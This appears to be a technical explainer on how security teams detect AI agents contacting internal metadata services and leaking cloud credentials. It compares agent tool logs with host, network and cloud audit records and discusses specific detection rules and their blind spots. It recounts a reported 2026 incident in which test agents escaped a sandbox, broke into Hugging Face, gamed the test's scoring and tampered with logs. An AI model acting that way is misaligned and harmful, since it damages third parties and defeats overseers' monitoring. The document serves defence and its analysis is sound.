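# Detecting internal network access and leaked credentials in AI agent logs

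## How an agent runs code and which records the run produces

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model pursues a goal by choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing the next one. Many agents can write and run programs. Such a program has the same access as the machine it runs on, so it may be able to contact addresses inside the operator's private network, and to read and print passwords or access keys. Security teams look for both events in telemetry, the records a running system produces about its activity. Agents make this difficult because the model writes the program moments before it runs, so usually no one has reviewed it, and because several systems, often under different owners, each record only part of the run.

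### The agent cycle

A language model only produces text. *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, says that the model "never runs anything on its own". Instead, the model emits a tool call, a request that the surrounding software run a named tool with given arguments. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. The model then either calls another tool or writes its answer.

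*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the same path into eight stages, from the user's prompt to the delivered answer. In this division, the stages where the model plans and the software executes can loop, so a single question may trigger dozens of tool calls while the user sees only the final text.

A code interpreter is one of these tools. It runs code that the model has written, usually in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can access. The code is passed as an argument of the tool call. In the sample request that AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, publishes for its own interpreter, one argument names the programming language and another contains the code. The interpreter then returns its output, which AWS's *CodeInterpreterResult* defines as the text that the code prints, plus error messages if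 the run fails.

Unlike an ordinary script, which prints text to a programmer's screen, an agent's script prints text into the conversation. The model reads that text at the next step, and any system that stores the conversation stores the text too.

The records available to an operator also depend on whose machine runs the code. With some tools, the operator's own application executes the request and returns the result. With others, as Anthropic explains, the model provider executes it and sends the operator a response showing the commands and their output. The operator can keep the commands and output in either case, but generally cannot see the processes and connections on a provider's machine. Sandboxes also differ in what they permit. The one in Anthropic's *Code execution tool* allows no outbound network requests, so a script there could not contact the operator's network. Others, including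 the AWS interpreter, can have network access and their own cloud identity.

### The metadata service and temporary credentials

A program on a cloud machine often needs to call other services on the same cloud, for instance to read a file from storage, and it has to prove its identity to do so. Cloud platforms let the operator assign the machine a role, which is a named identity with a set of permissions, and they issue short-lived keys for that role. The operator then doesn't have to save a permanent key on the machine, which matters because permanent keys tend to end up in source code and backups.

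The machine gets those keys from the metadata service, a local address on the cloud platform where it can read its own settings and temporary credentials. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* describes how this works on EC2, the company's rented virtual machines. AWS replaces the credentials automatically and makes new ones available at least five minutes before the old ones expire.

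Programs routinely read the metadata service because AWS's command-line program and software libraries fetch credentials from it automatically. A script that only saves a spreadsheet to cloud storage may contact the service even though the script's author, human or model, never typed the address.

An agent's runtime or code interpreter can also use the permissions of a cloud identity, called an execution role. Operators usually grant one for routine work. AWS's *Using Terminal Commands with an execution role* gives the example of an interpreter that needs to download files from S3, AWS's storage service, and upload its results. Once the operator has configured the role, the interpreter's virtual machine has a metadata service much like EC2's. *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which covers AWS's hosting service for agents and their tools, adds that this is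 true in every network mode. An AgentCore interpreter that has been cut off from the internet may therefore still be able to reach the role's credentials.

According to the same page, any code running inside the virtual machine can obtain the credentials by calling the metadata address. A library that needs them to open a file makes much the same request as a script written to display them. AWS advises keeping the role's permissions narrow, and its sample policy permits only reading and writing files in one named storage bucket. This limits what someone can do with a leaked key but does not prevent the leak.

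### A cost report that prints a key

For example, an employee might ask an agent in a company's finance department for a report on last month's cloud costs by team. The billing files are in a storage bucket, and the operator has given the code interpreter an execution role that can read them.

At one step the model submits a short script that requests the role's credentials from the metadata service and prints the whole reply. With the sample values from AWS's documentation, the reply contains a key identifier (`ASIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE`), a secret key (`wJalrXUtnFEMI/K7MDENG/bPxRfiCYEXAMPLEKEY`), a session token (shown only as the placeholder "token") and an expiry time. The model receives all this as interpreter output, then reads the billing files with an ordinary library and writes the report. The employee gets a correct table of costs, with no sign that the script retrieved credentials.

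The printed reply looks the same whether the explanation is innocent or malicious. For example, the model may have been checking which role it held because its first attempt to open the bucket failed. Or it may have followed an instruction that someone planted in a billing file, which security researchers call prompt injection. Zhang and colleagues list tool output as one route for such attacks.

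The credentials are exposed whatever the explanation. AWS notes that a caller using temporary credentials from outside the machine must supply the access key, the secret key and the session token, and the script printed all three. Anyone who can read that output, or a log containing it, can act with the role's permissions until the credentials expire, unless another restriction on the role prevents it.

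The example combines two events that can occur separately. When a library fetches credentials to open a file, the program contacts an internal address but doesn't print a secret. A script can also expose a password by printing it from a settings file, which requires no network request.

### The five records

The cost-report run could leave five records. In order of time, they are:

1. The user's prompt. The agent's application writes this one, if the operator has told it to keep conversations. It holds a request for a cost report and nothing suspicious. Its value is as context, since producing a table of costs does not normally involve displaying a key.

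2. The tool arguments. The agent's application or framework writes these, often as part of a span, which is a telemetry record of one timed step with links to the steps around it. A full record contains the script, so an analyst can see both the request to the metadata service and the print statement. The secret is absent, because the model wrote the script before the reply existed. Some installations keep only a content-free tool log, with the tool's name, the time, the size and whether the call succeeded. There the step looks like any other successful run.

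3. The process and its network connection. The machine's operating system, or a security sensor on it, can record that a process started and which address it contacted. Network equipment may record the connection separately.

4. The interpreter output. The interpreter produces it, and the agent's application receives it and may store it. If the stored copy is complete, it contains the key identifier, the secret key and the session token.

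5. Any later call to a cloud service with the same credentials. The cloud provider writes this in its cloud audit log, which on AWS is CloudTrail. The record comes into being only if someone uses the credentials for a call that the log covers.

On AWS, the third record does not show the script's connection. VPC Flow Logs summarize traffic to and from the network interfaces in a customer's private network, but they leave out traffic to and from the instance metadata address, according to AWS's *Flow log limitations*. Packet copying does not capture the connection either, since AWS's *Traffic Mirroring limitations* lists the metadata service among the traffic that AWS cannot mirror. A defender on AWS therefore needs a record from the host to see this connection.

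Such records can also come from outside the agent's own software. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, describes AgentSight, a system that attaches probes to the operating system's kernel and to the encryption library. It can watch both the traffic between the agent and its model and the effects of the agent's actions on the machine.

The fifth record can link a later call to the machine, but not conclusively. According to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, the entry for a call made with a role's temporary credentials can name the role and show when AWS issued the credentials. If they came from EC2's metadata service, the entry can show that too. But the key identifier may be missing or blank for security reasons, so an analyst cannot count on matching the printed key to the later call. The agent also uses the same role when it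 legitimately reads the billing files, so an entry under that role's name is evidence of theft only if something else about it is odd, such as where the call came from or which service it reached.

### Detection rules and the SIEM

Analysts can't read all of these logs by eye, so organisations send them to a security information and event management (SIEM) system. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) defines a SIEM as a software platform or appliance that collects, centralises and analyses log data for cyber security. Defenders store detection rules in the SIEM, where each rule is a query that runs over the logs and raises an alert when its conditions hold.

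Vendors already publish detection rules for agents. Google Cloud has one that detects an AI agent's attempt to fetch a service account token from the metadata server. The alert has Low severity by default, and Google advises responders to look for related findings, because the cause may be poor practice rather than an attack. detection.fyi's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Execution Role Used Outside Its Runtime* reproduces another rule, which uses the cloud audit log to raise an alert when an AgentCore execution role calls an AWS service that it has not called before. The reasoning is that these roles normally use only a handful of services for running models and storing telemetry, so a call to a different one, such as the service that stores passwords, suggests that someone has taken the credentials elsewhere.

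In the cost report example, Google's kind of rule applies when the script asks for the credentials. The audit-log rule has nothing to match at that point. It could match perhaps an hour later, if a thief tried the key on an unfamiliar service, but it could miss a thief who only read the bucket that the agent already reads. It might also raise a false alarm the first time the agent itself opened the bucket.

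A detection rule's precision is the share of its alerts that are correct, and its recall is the share of real events that raise an alert. In an invented example, a company's agents complete 2,000 runs in a week. A library contacts the metadata service in every run, and in 4 runs a script also prints the credentials. A rule that alerts on every contact has 100% recall for printed credentials, because it flags all 4 runs. Its precision is only 4 in 2,000, or 0.2%, and an analyst would soon stop reading its alerts. A second rule searches stored interpreter output for keys without error, but the company stored the output of only half its runs. If 2 of the 4 leaks are in that half, the second rule has 100% precision and 50% recall.

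Low precision is a familiar complaint. Petri's *CISA Releases Strategic Guidance to Strengthen SIEM and SOAR Deployment* reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency considers getting SIEM and SOAR platforms to raise alerts only for real incidents one of the biggest technical challenges. The loss of recall when a run's output isn't stored is harder to notice, because a leak in that run produces no alert to investigate.

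The choice of record limits what any detection rule can achieve, and defenders disagree about which record to use. Research systems are similarly split. Wang and colleagues find that most systems for logging agents build the logging into the agent's own software, where it can capture the model's request and the reason for each step. A smaller group records activity at outside boundaries, such as a network gateway or the operating system. These systems can record actions that the agent's software never logged, but they then have to work out which agent and which step caused them. Only a few systems combine the two approaches.

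One view is that defenders should alert on the agent's own tool records (the arguments and interpreter output), because the script and the printed secret appear there in readable form, next to the request that led to them. The opposing view is that they should alert on records that the host, network and cloud account keep outside the agent, because those can show what the code did even when the agent's software logged the step badly or not at all.

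## The case for alerting on the agent's own tool records

When an alert fires, an analyst has to find out who started the run, what that person asked for and whether the action made sense for that request. Defenders who favour the agent's own tool records argue that host, network and cloud logs rarely contain this information, because the systems that write them never receive the request.

Suppose 40 employees use the finance agent from the cost-report example, and every run uses the same execution role. A host sensor can identify the process that contacted the metadata service, and the cloud audit log can identify the role, but neither shows which employee started the run unless the operator has built a way to pass the name along. The agent's application has the name because the employee logged in and typed the prompt there. It also handled the tool call and received the output. If the application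 records all of these with the same identifiers, an analyst can trace the printed key back to the script, the prompt and the employee.

The surrounding steps are also the best available evidence of why the script ran, which neither the printed credentials nor a host sensor's record can show. If the model was troubleshooting, the tool records would probably contain a failed attempt to open the bucket shortly before the script. If it was following a prompt injection, they would probably contain an earlier tool result with the planted instruction. These steps don't prove why the script ran, because a model may fetch credentials for a reason that appears nowhere in the text, but they give the analyst a place to start investigating.

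MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, lists this kind of record-keeping as mitigation AML.M0024, AI Telemetry Logging, which recommends logging the inputs and outputs of deployed models. An agent's model outputs tool calls and receives their results as input, so a log that followed this advice in full would contain both the script and the printed key.

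### Calls that never ran

Agent software can block a tool call before it runs, either because the user rejects it or because a list of permitted and forbidden commands rules it out. A blocked call starts no process and opens no connection, so the host, the network and the cloud account have nothing to record, and only the agent's software can log the attempt.

Defenders want to see failed attempts, which can give early warning. An agent that repeatedly tries and fails to read credentials may be working from a poisoned file. A defender who finds that file can remove it before an agent with looser permissions opens it.

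The argument is weaker for a call that starts and then fails. If a firewall blocks the script's connection, the firewall can log the block, and the tool record may contain only an error message.

### What three levels of logging capture

Wang and colleagues divide agent logging into three levels. Execution-level logging links many steps to one run. In the cost report, it would show that the credentials script and the later read of the billing files belonged to the same job. Invocation-level logging records each call to a model or a tool, so it would include the script and its output. Communication-level logging records what passes between agents or between parts of a system. If a general assistant had handed the cost question to the finance agent, this level would connect the leaked key to the employee's original conversation with the assistant.

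According to the survey, existing approaches cover activity inside one agent well but record interactions between agents less consistently. Most record inputs, outputs and timings. Fewer record the reasoning behind an action or the permissions that governed it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the extra work of exposing the reasoning and permissions and attaching them to the right action, whereas software can observe inputs and outputs directly.

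The case for alerting on tool records is weaker for many current systems. Its attribution argument depends on a record that links the tool call to the user, the prompt and the permission decision, and developers often leave some of those fields out.

### A minimum record for each tool call

A record with the following 13 fields would support both kinds of alert and the investigation that follows.

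| Field | Use |
| --- | --- |
| Time | Puts the call in order among the other steps and helps match it to host and cloud records |
| User | Gives the analyst a person to contact and shows whether one account is behind several alerts |
| Agent and version | Shows whether a new behaviour began with an update |
| Session | Groups the calls from one conversation |
| Prompt identifier | Leads to the request that set off the call |
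| Call identifier | Joins the permission decision, arguments and output of the same call |
| Tool name | Lets a rule cover only tools that can run code or open connections |
| Arguments | Contain the script, which a rule can search for internal addresses |
| Output | Contains the printed text, which a rule can search for credential-like strings |
| Success or error | Separates a request that returned credentials from one that failed |
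| Permission decision | Shows whether the software allowed the call, and on whose authority |
| Execution identity | Tells responders which role to restrict and what a thief could do with it |
| Destination address | Lets a rule match an internal address without reading code |

All the calls made for one prompt share a prompt identifier, which an analyst uses to see everything the agent did for that request. Each call also has its own call identifier, which the analyst uses to find the output of a particular script.

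### OpenTelemetry's execute_tool span

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common telemetry formats, so that records from different products can go into one system. Its semantic conventions are agreed names for the fields in those records. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span called `execute_tool`, which describes a single run of a tool.

The span must include the operation's name and, if the run failed, an error type. The tool's name is recommended, as are the call identifier and the tool's type and description where available. The arguments and result are opt-in, so software should leave them out until the operator turns them on. Both carry a warning that they may contain sensitive information.

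With these defaults, the credentials script in the cost report would produce a span with the name `execute_tool code_interpreter`, a start and end time, and a call identifier. The log would include none of the tool call's content, so neither detection rule would have anything to search, even though the operator had adopted the standard correctly.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* put the agent's name, identifier and version, along with the conversation identifier, on `invoke_agent`, the span for the agent's whole run, rather than on the tool span. To identify the agent responsible, a rule that matches a tool span therefore has to follow the trace up to the `invoke_agent` span, which works only if the SIEM received both spans. Developers may also copy the conversation identifier onto other spans, which simplifies the search.

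The field list for `execute_tool` has no fields for the user, the permission decision, the execution identity or the destination address. TinyFish, a vendor's newsletter, criticises the conventions for having no attribute for a human approval decision and nothing that links an approval to the approved action. Operators who want these fields have to add them.

Interpreter output can also appear in the span for a call to the model. That span has an opt-in field for the chat history sent to the model, and the sample history in the conventions includes a tool call and its response, both with the same call identifier. A printed key will therefore appear in the history for the next model call, even if the tool's own span omitted it.

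These conventions are still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Boyu Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, where they have the status "Development" and, as of 21 August, no official release. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice confirms that the project no longer maintains the old pages. The last numbered version in the release history compiled by the database vendor Greptime (2026) is v1.41, which made the tool's name a required part of the `execute_tool` span name.

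An update to field names could disable a detection rule. Version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's conventions replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. A rule that filters on the old name would find no matches in the new data, which would look the same as finding nothing wrong. OpenTelemetry also tells software that used v1.36 or earlier to keep emitting its existing format by default. Two agents in the same company may therefore use different names for the same field, and a rule has to allow for both.

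### Claude Code's events and settings

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and edits files and runs commands on a developer's machine or in the cloud. It can export its logs through OpenTelemetry, but the export is off until someone configures it. The logs mostly use Claude Code's own names for events and fields, so a rule written for the `execute_tool` span would not match them.

The two most important events here are `tool_decision` and `tool_result`. According to Anthropic's monitoring documentation, Claude Code logs `tool_decision` when it accepts or rejects a tool call and `tool_result` when the tool has finished. A rejected call produces no `tool_result`, so searching only the results would miss every refused attempt.

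The `tool_decision` event also has a `source` field, which shows whether a user clicked "No", a user dismissed the question without answering, or the software decided automatically. Automatic decisions have the value `config`, and the event does not show whether the cause was company policy, a user's saved rules, a tool that Claude Code considers inherently safe, or something else. The field is useful when a script has printed a key, because an accepted call marked `config` is one that no one had to approve at the time.

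Claude Code connects events with two identifiers. Every event between one user prompt and the next has the same `prompt.id`, and the `tool_decision` and `tool_result` events for a single call share a `tool_use_id`. The arguments on these two events can differ, because the permission step may rewrite a command before it runs. Rules should therefore search `tool_decision` for what the model attempted and `tool_result` for what ran.

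By default, the result event gives the tool's name, whether it succeeded, how long it took and the size of its input and output in bytes. Separate settings add the content:

| Setting | What it adds |
| --- | --- |
| `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS=1` | The text of the user's prompt |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1` | Tool arguments, including the full shell command, and full error messages |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT=1` | Tool output, including what shell commands print, on trace spans |
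| `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` | The full requests to the model and its responses, which contain the conversation so far |

Anthropic's sample SIEM configuration uses the second setting. This setting records enough for a rule to search commands for internal addresses. It also records whether the agent asked to run a shell command outside the sandbox, which a rule can use as a further condition.

A rule that detects printed keys needs the text that commands print, but the `tool_result` event doesn't include that text under any of these settings, except for error messages. To get it, an operator has to either turn on tracing, which is a beta feature, and add the third setting, or turn on raw API bodies. Several of these fields have length limits, and some calls produce no output record.

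When raw API bodies are logged, each request contains the conversation so far, so a key printed at the third step appears again in every later request. A rule that alerts on every match would report one leak many times. Grouping the matches by call identifier reduces these to one alert, though the extra copies of the key remain in the log.

Even in these bodies, Claude Code always redacts the model's extended thinking, the working text that some models produce before they answer. This leaves only the prompt, the visible replies and the sequence of tool calls as evidence of intent.

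The records also don't always identify the person using the agent. Niemi, in an article for the software company Elastic, writes that every event includes the user's email address and organisation. But according to Anthropic's documentation, a session has those fields when the developer signs in with a Claude account, while a session that uses a plain API key or runs through another company's cloud has only a session identifier and an installation identifier. The operator then has to add the user's name through a custom setting. Anthropic also warns operators not to rely on the user fields to identify who made a request in Slack channels where several people share one Claude identity.

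When an agent delegates work to a second agent, called a subagent, the trace can preserve the connection between them. According to Anthropic's documentation for its agent toolkit, a subagent's spans nest under the tool call that started it, so an analyst can follow the subagent's commands back to the original prompt. Wang and colleagues found this communication-level information less consistently elsewhere.

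Logging defaults can differ between products from the same company. According to Niemi, Claude Code redacts prompts and tool arguments unless the operator enables logging for them, while Cowork, another Anthropic agent, exports full detail and takes its settings from a central admin page. A defender should check a sample of real events from each product before writing a rule for it. Administrators can put Claude Code's export settings in a managed file so that a project's configuration can't turn the logs off.

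### The cost report as one record

The record below shows how the credentials step might look with all the minimum fields filled in. The key values are AWS's published samples, the rest is invented, and the script is shortened.

```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-05T09:14:07Z",
  "user": "j.ortiz@example.com",
  "agent": "finance-reports",
  "agent_version": "2.3.1",
  "session_id": "sess-4821",
  "prompt_id": "prompt-0196",
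  "call_id": "call-0003",
  "tool_name": "code_interpreter",
  "arguments": {
    "language": "python",
    "code": "reply = get('http://169.254.169.254/...')\nprint(reply)"
  },
  "output": "AccessKeyId: ASIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE, SecretAccessKey: wJalrXUtnFEMI/K7MDENG/bPxRfiCYEXAMPLEKEY, Token: token, Expiration: 2026-10-05T15:09:54Z",
  "success": true,
  "permission_decision": "accept",
  "permission_source": "config",
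  "execution_identity": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/finance-reports-interpreter",
  "destination_address": "169.254.169.254",
  "destination_source": "arguments"
}
```

Either detection rule could match this record, one on the metadata service's address in the script and the other on the key in the output. A rule that required both would flag this step but not the thousands of runs in which a library fetches credentials without printing them.

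The analyst who receives the alert can search for `prompt-0196` and find that the employee asked for a table of costs by team. The search also returns the other calls made for that prompt. If `call-0002` was a failed attempt to open the billing bucket, clumsy troubleshooting is the more likely explanation. If it was a successful read of a file that contained instructions to an AI agent, the analyst has found the probable cause and knows which file to remove.

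The remaining fields help with the response. The permission source shows that nobody had to approve this script, so the company may want to require approval for similar ones. The execution identity field identifies the role that responders need to restrict, and the expiry time in the output shows that the credentials will work for just under six hours.

The last two identifying fields, the role and the destination, are the hardest for the agent's application to supply. It can copy the role from its own configuration, as long as someone keeps that configuration consistent with the role actually in use. For a tool that fetches a web page, the destination is one of the arguments. A code interpreter's arguments contain a program instead, so the application has to extract the address from the code, as the `destination_source` field in the sample indicates. The extracted address shows where the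 script was meant to connect. If the script relies on a library to contact the metadata service, the code contains no address to extract, and the destination field stays empty unless a sensor on the host fills it in.

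## The case for alerting on host, network and cloud account records

A tool record contains the code that the model submitted, which may not show what the machine did next. If the model submits a single line that runs a file called `clean_billing.py`, the record contains the file's name but not its contents. The file might only tidy a spreadsheet, or it might also read saved passwords and connect to a database on the internal network. Defenders who favour host, network and cloud account records want to alert on those effects. Any program has to open a file to read it and connect to a server to query it, and other systems can record both.

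These defenders also want a record that the agent doesn't write. An agent's application logs its own steps, so a bug, a default setting or an attacker who controls the application can leave the log incomplete. The operating system, the network equipment and the cloud provider keep separate records, which a fault in the agent's logging doesn't affect.

### What each record shows

A program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or make a connection. Each request to the kernel is a system call. A sensor on the host can record each call, the process that made it and that process's parent. The resulting process tree lets an analyst trace a suspicious file read back through several short-lived processes to the agent.

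Hernández and Lo Prete (2026, *AI coding agents are running on your machines*) used this method for the security company Sysdig to observe Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI. In one session, an agent went through its cycle five times in ten seconds and started a new shell for each command. The developer received a single response, while the kernel recorded 64 program launches and several outbound connections.

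The Sysdig rules detect what an agent does, whatever caused it. An agent might read a credentials file because someone planted an instruction in a document, or because it connected to a malicious tool server. Either way it has to read the file, so one rule covers both attacks. Hernández and Lo Prete add that agents' permission prompts and built-in sandboxes run inside the agent's own process, where an attacker who manipulates the agent may be able to disable them. Sysdig sells this kind of monitoring, but the reasoning applies equally to Falco, the open-source sensor they also used.

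Network records cover traffic that leaves the host, and typically give the source and destination addresses, the time and the amount of data. A program usually looks up a server's address before connecting to it by name, and a log of those lookups can show that an ordinary-looking name in a script, such as `billing-db`, points to an internal address. Most traffic is encrypted, so a connection record rarely shows what the server sent back.

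The cloud audit log records calls to cloud services, if the operator has turned on the events that are off by default. An entry normally gives the caller's identity and network address, the service and the operation. It can give these details even when the call comes from a machine the operator has never seen and so has no host sensor on.

In the cost report, a host sensor could record the connection to the metadata service but probably not the printed key, because such sensors usually log a process's actions, not the text it prints. Defenders who rely on these records have to catch a leaked credential when a program collects it or when someone uses it.

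### Google's runtime and audit-log detectors

Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a service with two groups of detectors for agents that run on Agent Runtime, Google's hosting service. One group monitors the environment in which the agent runs. The other, which Google calls control-plane detectors, analyses logs.

The runtime detectors rely on a watcher process that collects information about processes, scripts and libraries while the agent works. Some of these detectors match specific behaviour, such as a command that searches the container for private keys or passwords, or a shell started by a program that doesn't normally start one. Others use a machine-learning model to judge whether a Bash or Python script is malicious. The model examines the script's content instead of comparing it with a list of known attacks, so Google says it can also identify new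 malicious code. The credential-search detectors seem fairly recent, since they aren't in an older Google Cloud list from when the hosting service was still called Agent Engine.

The control-plane detectors read audit logs for identities and databases, among other sources. One raises a Medium-severity alert when an agent's identity repeatedly gets permission errors while attempting changes across several services. Another raises an alert when an agent's identity looks up its own permissions, rated Low if Google's systems allowed the request and High if they refused it. Both are plausible early signs of misuse, because someone who has just stolen a credential may not know what it can do.

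Runtime detectors and cloud audit logs can together trace more of a theft than either could alone. A runtime detector can report a search for keys inside the container. If the thief then uses a key from another machine, the detector can't see it, but the audit log can still record the calls.

Google's service doesn't rely entirely on outside records, however. Its detectors for port scanning and metadata access use the Agent Runtime logs, which Google describes as the standard output and error streams. An alert from either may therefore depend on what the agent's software prints.

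The watcher can also take up to a minute to start. The session that Hernández and Lo Prete recorded lasted ten seconds, so a short job in a new environment could finish before monitoring began. Google processes the collected data in memory and keeps none of it unless it finds an incident. This means secrets end up in fewer places, but an analyst who later learns of a new attack can't search earlier runs for it. Google still labels all the agent detectors in its overview as previews and gives no figures for their precision or recall.

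### Elastic's rule for stolen execution-role credentials

A cloud service identifies a caller by the credentials sent with the request. If a thief uses the credentials from the cost report, CloudTrail records the interpreter's role as the caller, as it does when the agent makes a call, so the identity in the entry can't be used to tell the thief from the agent.

Elastic's rule for AgentCore roles therefore looks for a role that behaves unusually. An entry in CloudTrail has to meet five conditions:

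| Condition | Purpose |
| --- | --- |
| The caller is using an assumed role | Limits the rule to temporary role credentials |
| The role's name begins with `AgentCore-` or contains `BedrockAgentCore` | Selects roles that probably belong to agents |
| The call succeeded | Leaves out requests that AWS refused |
| The service is not one of nine excluded services | Removes the routine work of an agent |
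| The role has not called that service before | Limits the alert to new behaviour |

Four of the excluded services belong to Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI models and agents. Three handle logs, traces and performance measurements, and two store container images.

The last condition compares the call with the role's history. Suppose a role named `AgentCore-support` has called only Bedrock and the logging service since the operator created it. Someone then uses its credentials to read a password from Secrets Manager, AWS's store for passwords and keys. The call succeeds, the service is not on the excluded list and the role has not called it before. The rule runs every five minutes, so a High-severity alert should follow soon after the log entry reaches the SIEM.

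The analyst still has to work out who made the call. Elastic recommends comparing the call's source address, network owner and client software with those of the AgentCore service. A call from an outside network is strong evidence that the credentials were stolen. If the call came from the agent's usual environment, the cause could be a new feature or an agent following a planted instruction, and the analyst needs other records to tell which.

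The rule silently skips any role whose name matches neither of its patterns, such as `finance-reports-interpreter` in the sample record for the cost report. It would ignore every call made with that role, including a thief's. Elastic warns that role names may differ and tells operators to adjust the filter. It would be safer to filter on a list of the roles that the operator's runtimes and interpreters have, as long as someone updates the list when a team adds an agent.

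Elastic's rule also misses a thief who uses only the services it excludes. In a scenario on the AWS security blog, AWS refuses an intruder's attempts to use its identity service. The intruder then turns to Bedrock, which the compromised role can reach, and later moves to another AWS region. If the role had belonged to AgentCore, Elastic's rule would have missed both the refused calls and the Bedrock calls, because it ignores failures and excludes Bedrock. A defender could cover part of this gap with a second rule for repeated refusals, like the one Google offers, and a third for Bedrock calls from an unfamiliar network.

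The exclusion for logging is risky if the role can read logs. If the operator stores interpreter output in those logs, they may contain printed keys, and the rule would not alert on a thief searching for them.

The rule raises false alarms when developers connect an agent to a new service, because it flags the first legitimate call. Elastic suggests confirming that the team approved the integration and then excluding that role and service from the rule. The exclusion also covers a thief who uses that role to call that service, so an operator who approves many integrations gradually loses coverage. Even without an exclusion, a service stops being new after the first call, so an analyst who wrongly dismisses the first alert probably won't get another when the thief returns to the same service.

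### The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking part in an OpenAI test called ExploitGym, which measures how well models find and exploit software vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, they escaped their sandbox, found exposed Hugging Face user credentials on the internet and used them to begin the intrusion.

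The agents first stole production credentials by getting a machine that processes datasets to disclose its own local files, not through the metadata service. According to Elastic's analysis, their early requests for cloud metadata had failed because Hugging Face's dataset system only accepted web addresses on an approved list. OpenAI reports that the disclosed material included the machine's environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, and that these contained credentials for Hugging Face's production environment. Later that day, agents ran commands on such machines and from there obtained temporary credentials from the metadata service.

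A rule that alerted only on successful access to the metadata service would therefore have missed the first theft. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* points out that environment variables have no audit trail, so a program can read a password from them without any service logging it. A host sensor can help, and Elastic already has a rule for processes that collect secrets from environment variables.

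Elastic recommends host and container telemetry to detect an intruder collecting credentials. It recommends AWS CloudTrail and the audit log of Kubernetes, the software that manages containers across Hugging Face's machines, to detect the later use of those credentials. Those logs can show an intruder checking its permissions, reading stored secrets or asking AWS which identity it holds. Elastic based its analysis of what its products could detect on public reports. It doesn't claim complete coverage, and the analysis is not evidence that its rules fired during the Hugging Face intrusion.

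Hugging Face also used outside records to assess the damage. The agents logged in to an internal database with a password from the environment variables, so the login would have looked valid. According to Delinea, Hugging Face then checked the database's audit log and found that the compromised machines had written nothing to the database. Network flow logs showed no bulk copying. An agent's tool log could show the commands it sent, but the database's log is better evidence of what the database did with them.

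Tailscale (2026), which makes private-network software, writes that the agent also ran the company's software with logging turned off at one point. If a customer has enabled Tailscale's network flow logs, they also collect reports from the machine at the other end of each connection, so turning off logging on one machine doesn't hide the connection.

OpenAI's security monitoring raised alerts both before and after the intrusion. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported port scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it. On 19 July, the tool reported unusual identity-related calls by roles belonging to a package server, the same kind of signal Elastic's AgentCore rule uses. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed it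 had already replaced two of them.

These alerts partly support the case for outside records. The June alert was correct but did not lead OpenAI to stop the run. The July alert started the response that uncovered OpenAI's part in the intrusion, but it came six days after the intrusion ended. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

The reconstruction also depended on the agents' own records. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) is the company's timeline of the attack, and Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes its summary. Hugging Face didn't operate the agents, so it had no tool log of its own. It recovered about 17,600 actions from agent logs on an outside sandbox that the agents had used as a base, then matched them with logs from its own processing machines, containers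 and API. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company had identified OpenAI's models as the source, already reported unauthorised access to internal datasets and several credentials.

Motive was harder to establish from outside. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had access that Hugging Face lacked. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, which evaluates AI models, studying the agents' behaviour. In a summary for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents developed a universal cheat for the test within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting cheats. The two explanations overlap, but a defender would look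 for different things next depending on which one they accepted.

Greenblatt also reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs, which is a good reason to keep records where an agent can't change them. A host sensor doesn't guarantee that. OpenAI reports that agents gained full administrator rights on at least one Hugging Face production machine, and an administrator can usually stop a sensor or alter local files. Records are safer if another system writes them, as with a cloud audit log, or if the host has already sent a copy to the SIEM.

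OpenAI's plan after the incident includes tighter network access, better security alerts and more monitoring of chain of thought, the working text that a model writes before it acts.

### What these records leave out

Defenders who favour tool records can accept that host, network and cloud account records are better evidence of what a program did, but they object that an alert based on those records often leaves the analyst unable to explain why the program did it. Hernández and Lo Prete concede that prompt injection happens inside the model, where it isn't visible from the kernel. Their sensor can detect that an agent read a credentials file, but it can't show which sentence in a document led to the read, or which of several users had asked for the work.

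Even identifying the agent takes effort. Gemini CLI runs on Node.js, a common program for running JavaScript, so it can look like any other Node.js application in a list of processes. Hernández and Lo Prete had to work out a separate way to recognise each of the three agents. They also found that ordinary baselines work poorly for agents, because an agent's behaviour changes with its prompt and it can legitimately take a very wide range of actions.

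An operator can reduce the attribution problem by giving each run its own container and storing the container's identifier with the prompt identifier. The operator could then trace a host alert to one request and one user. But this relies on the agent's application to record the link, so the operator still needs a reliable tool log.

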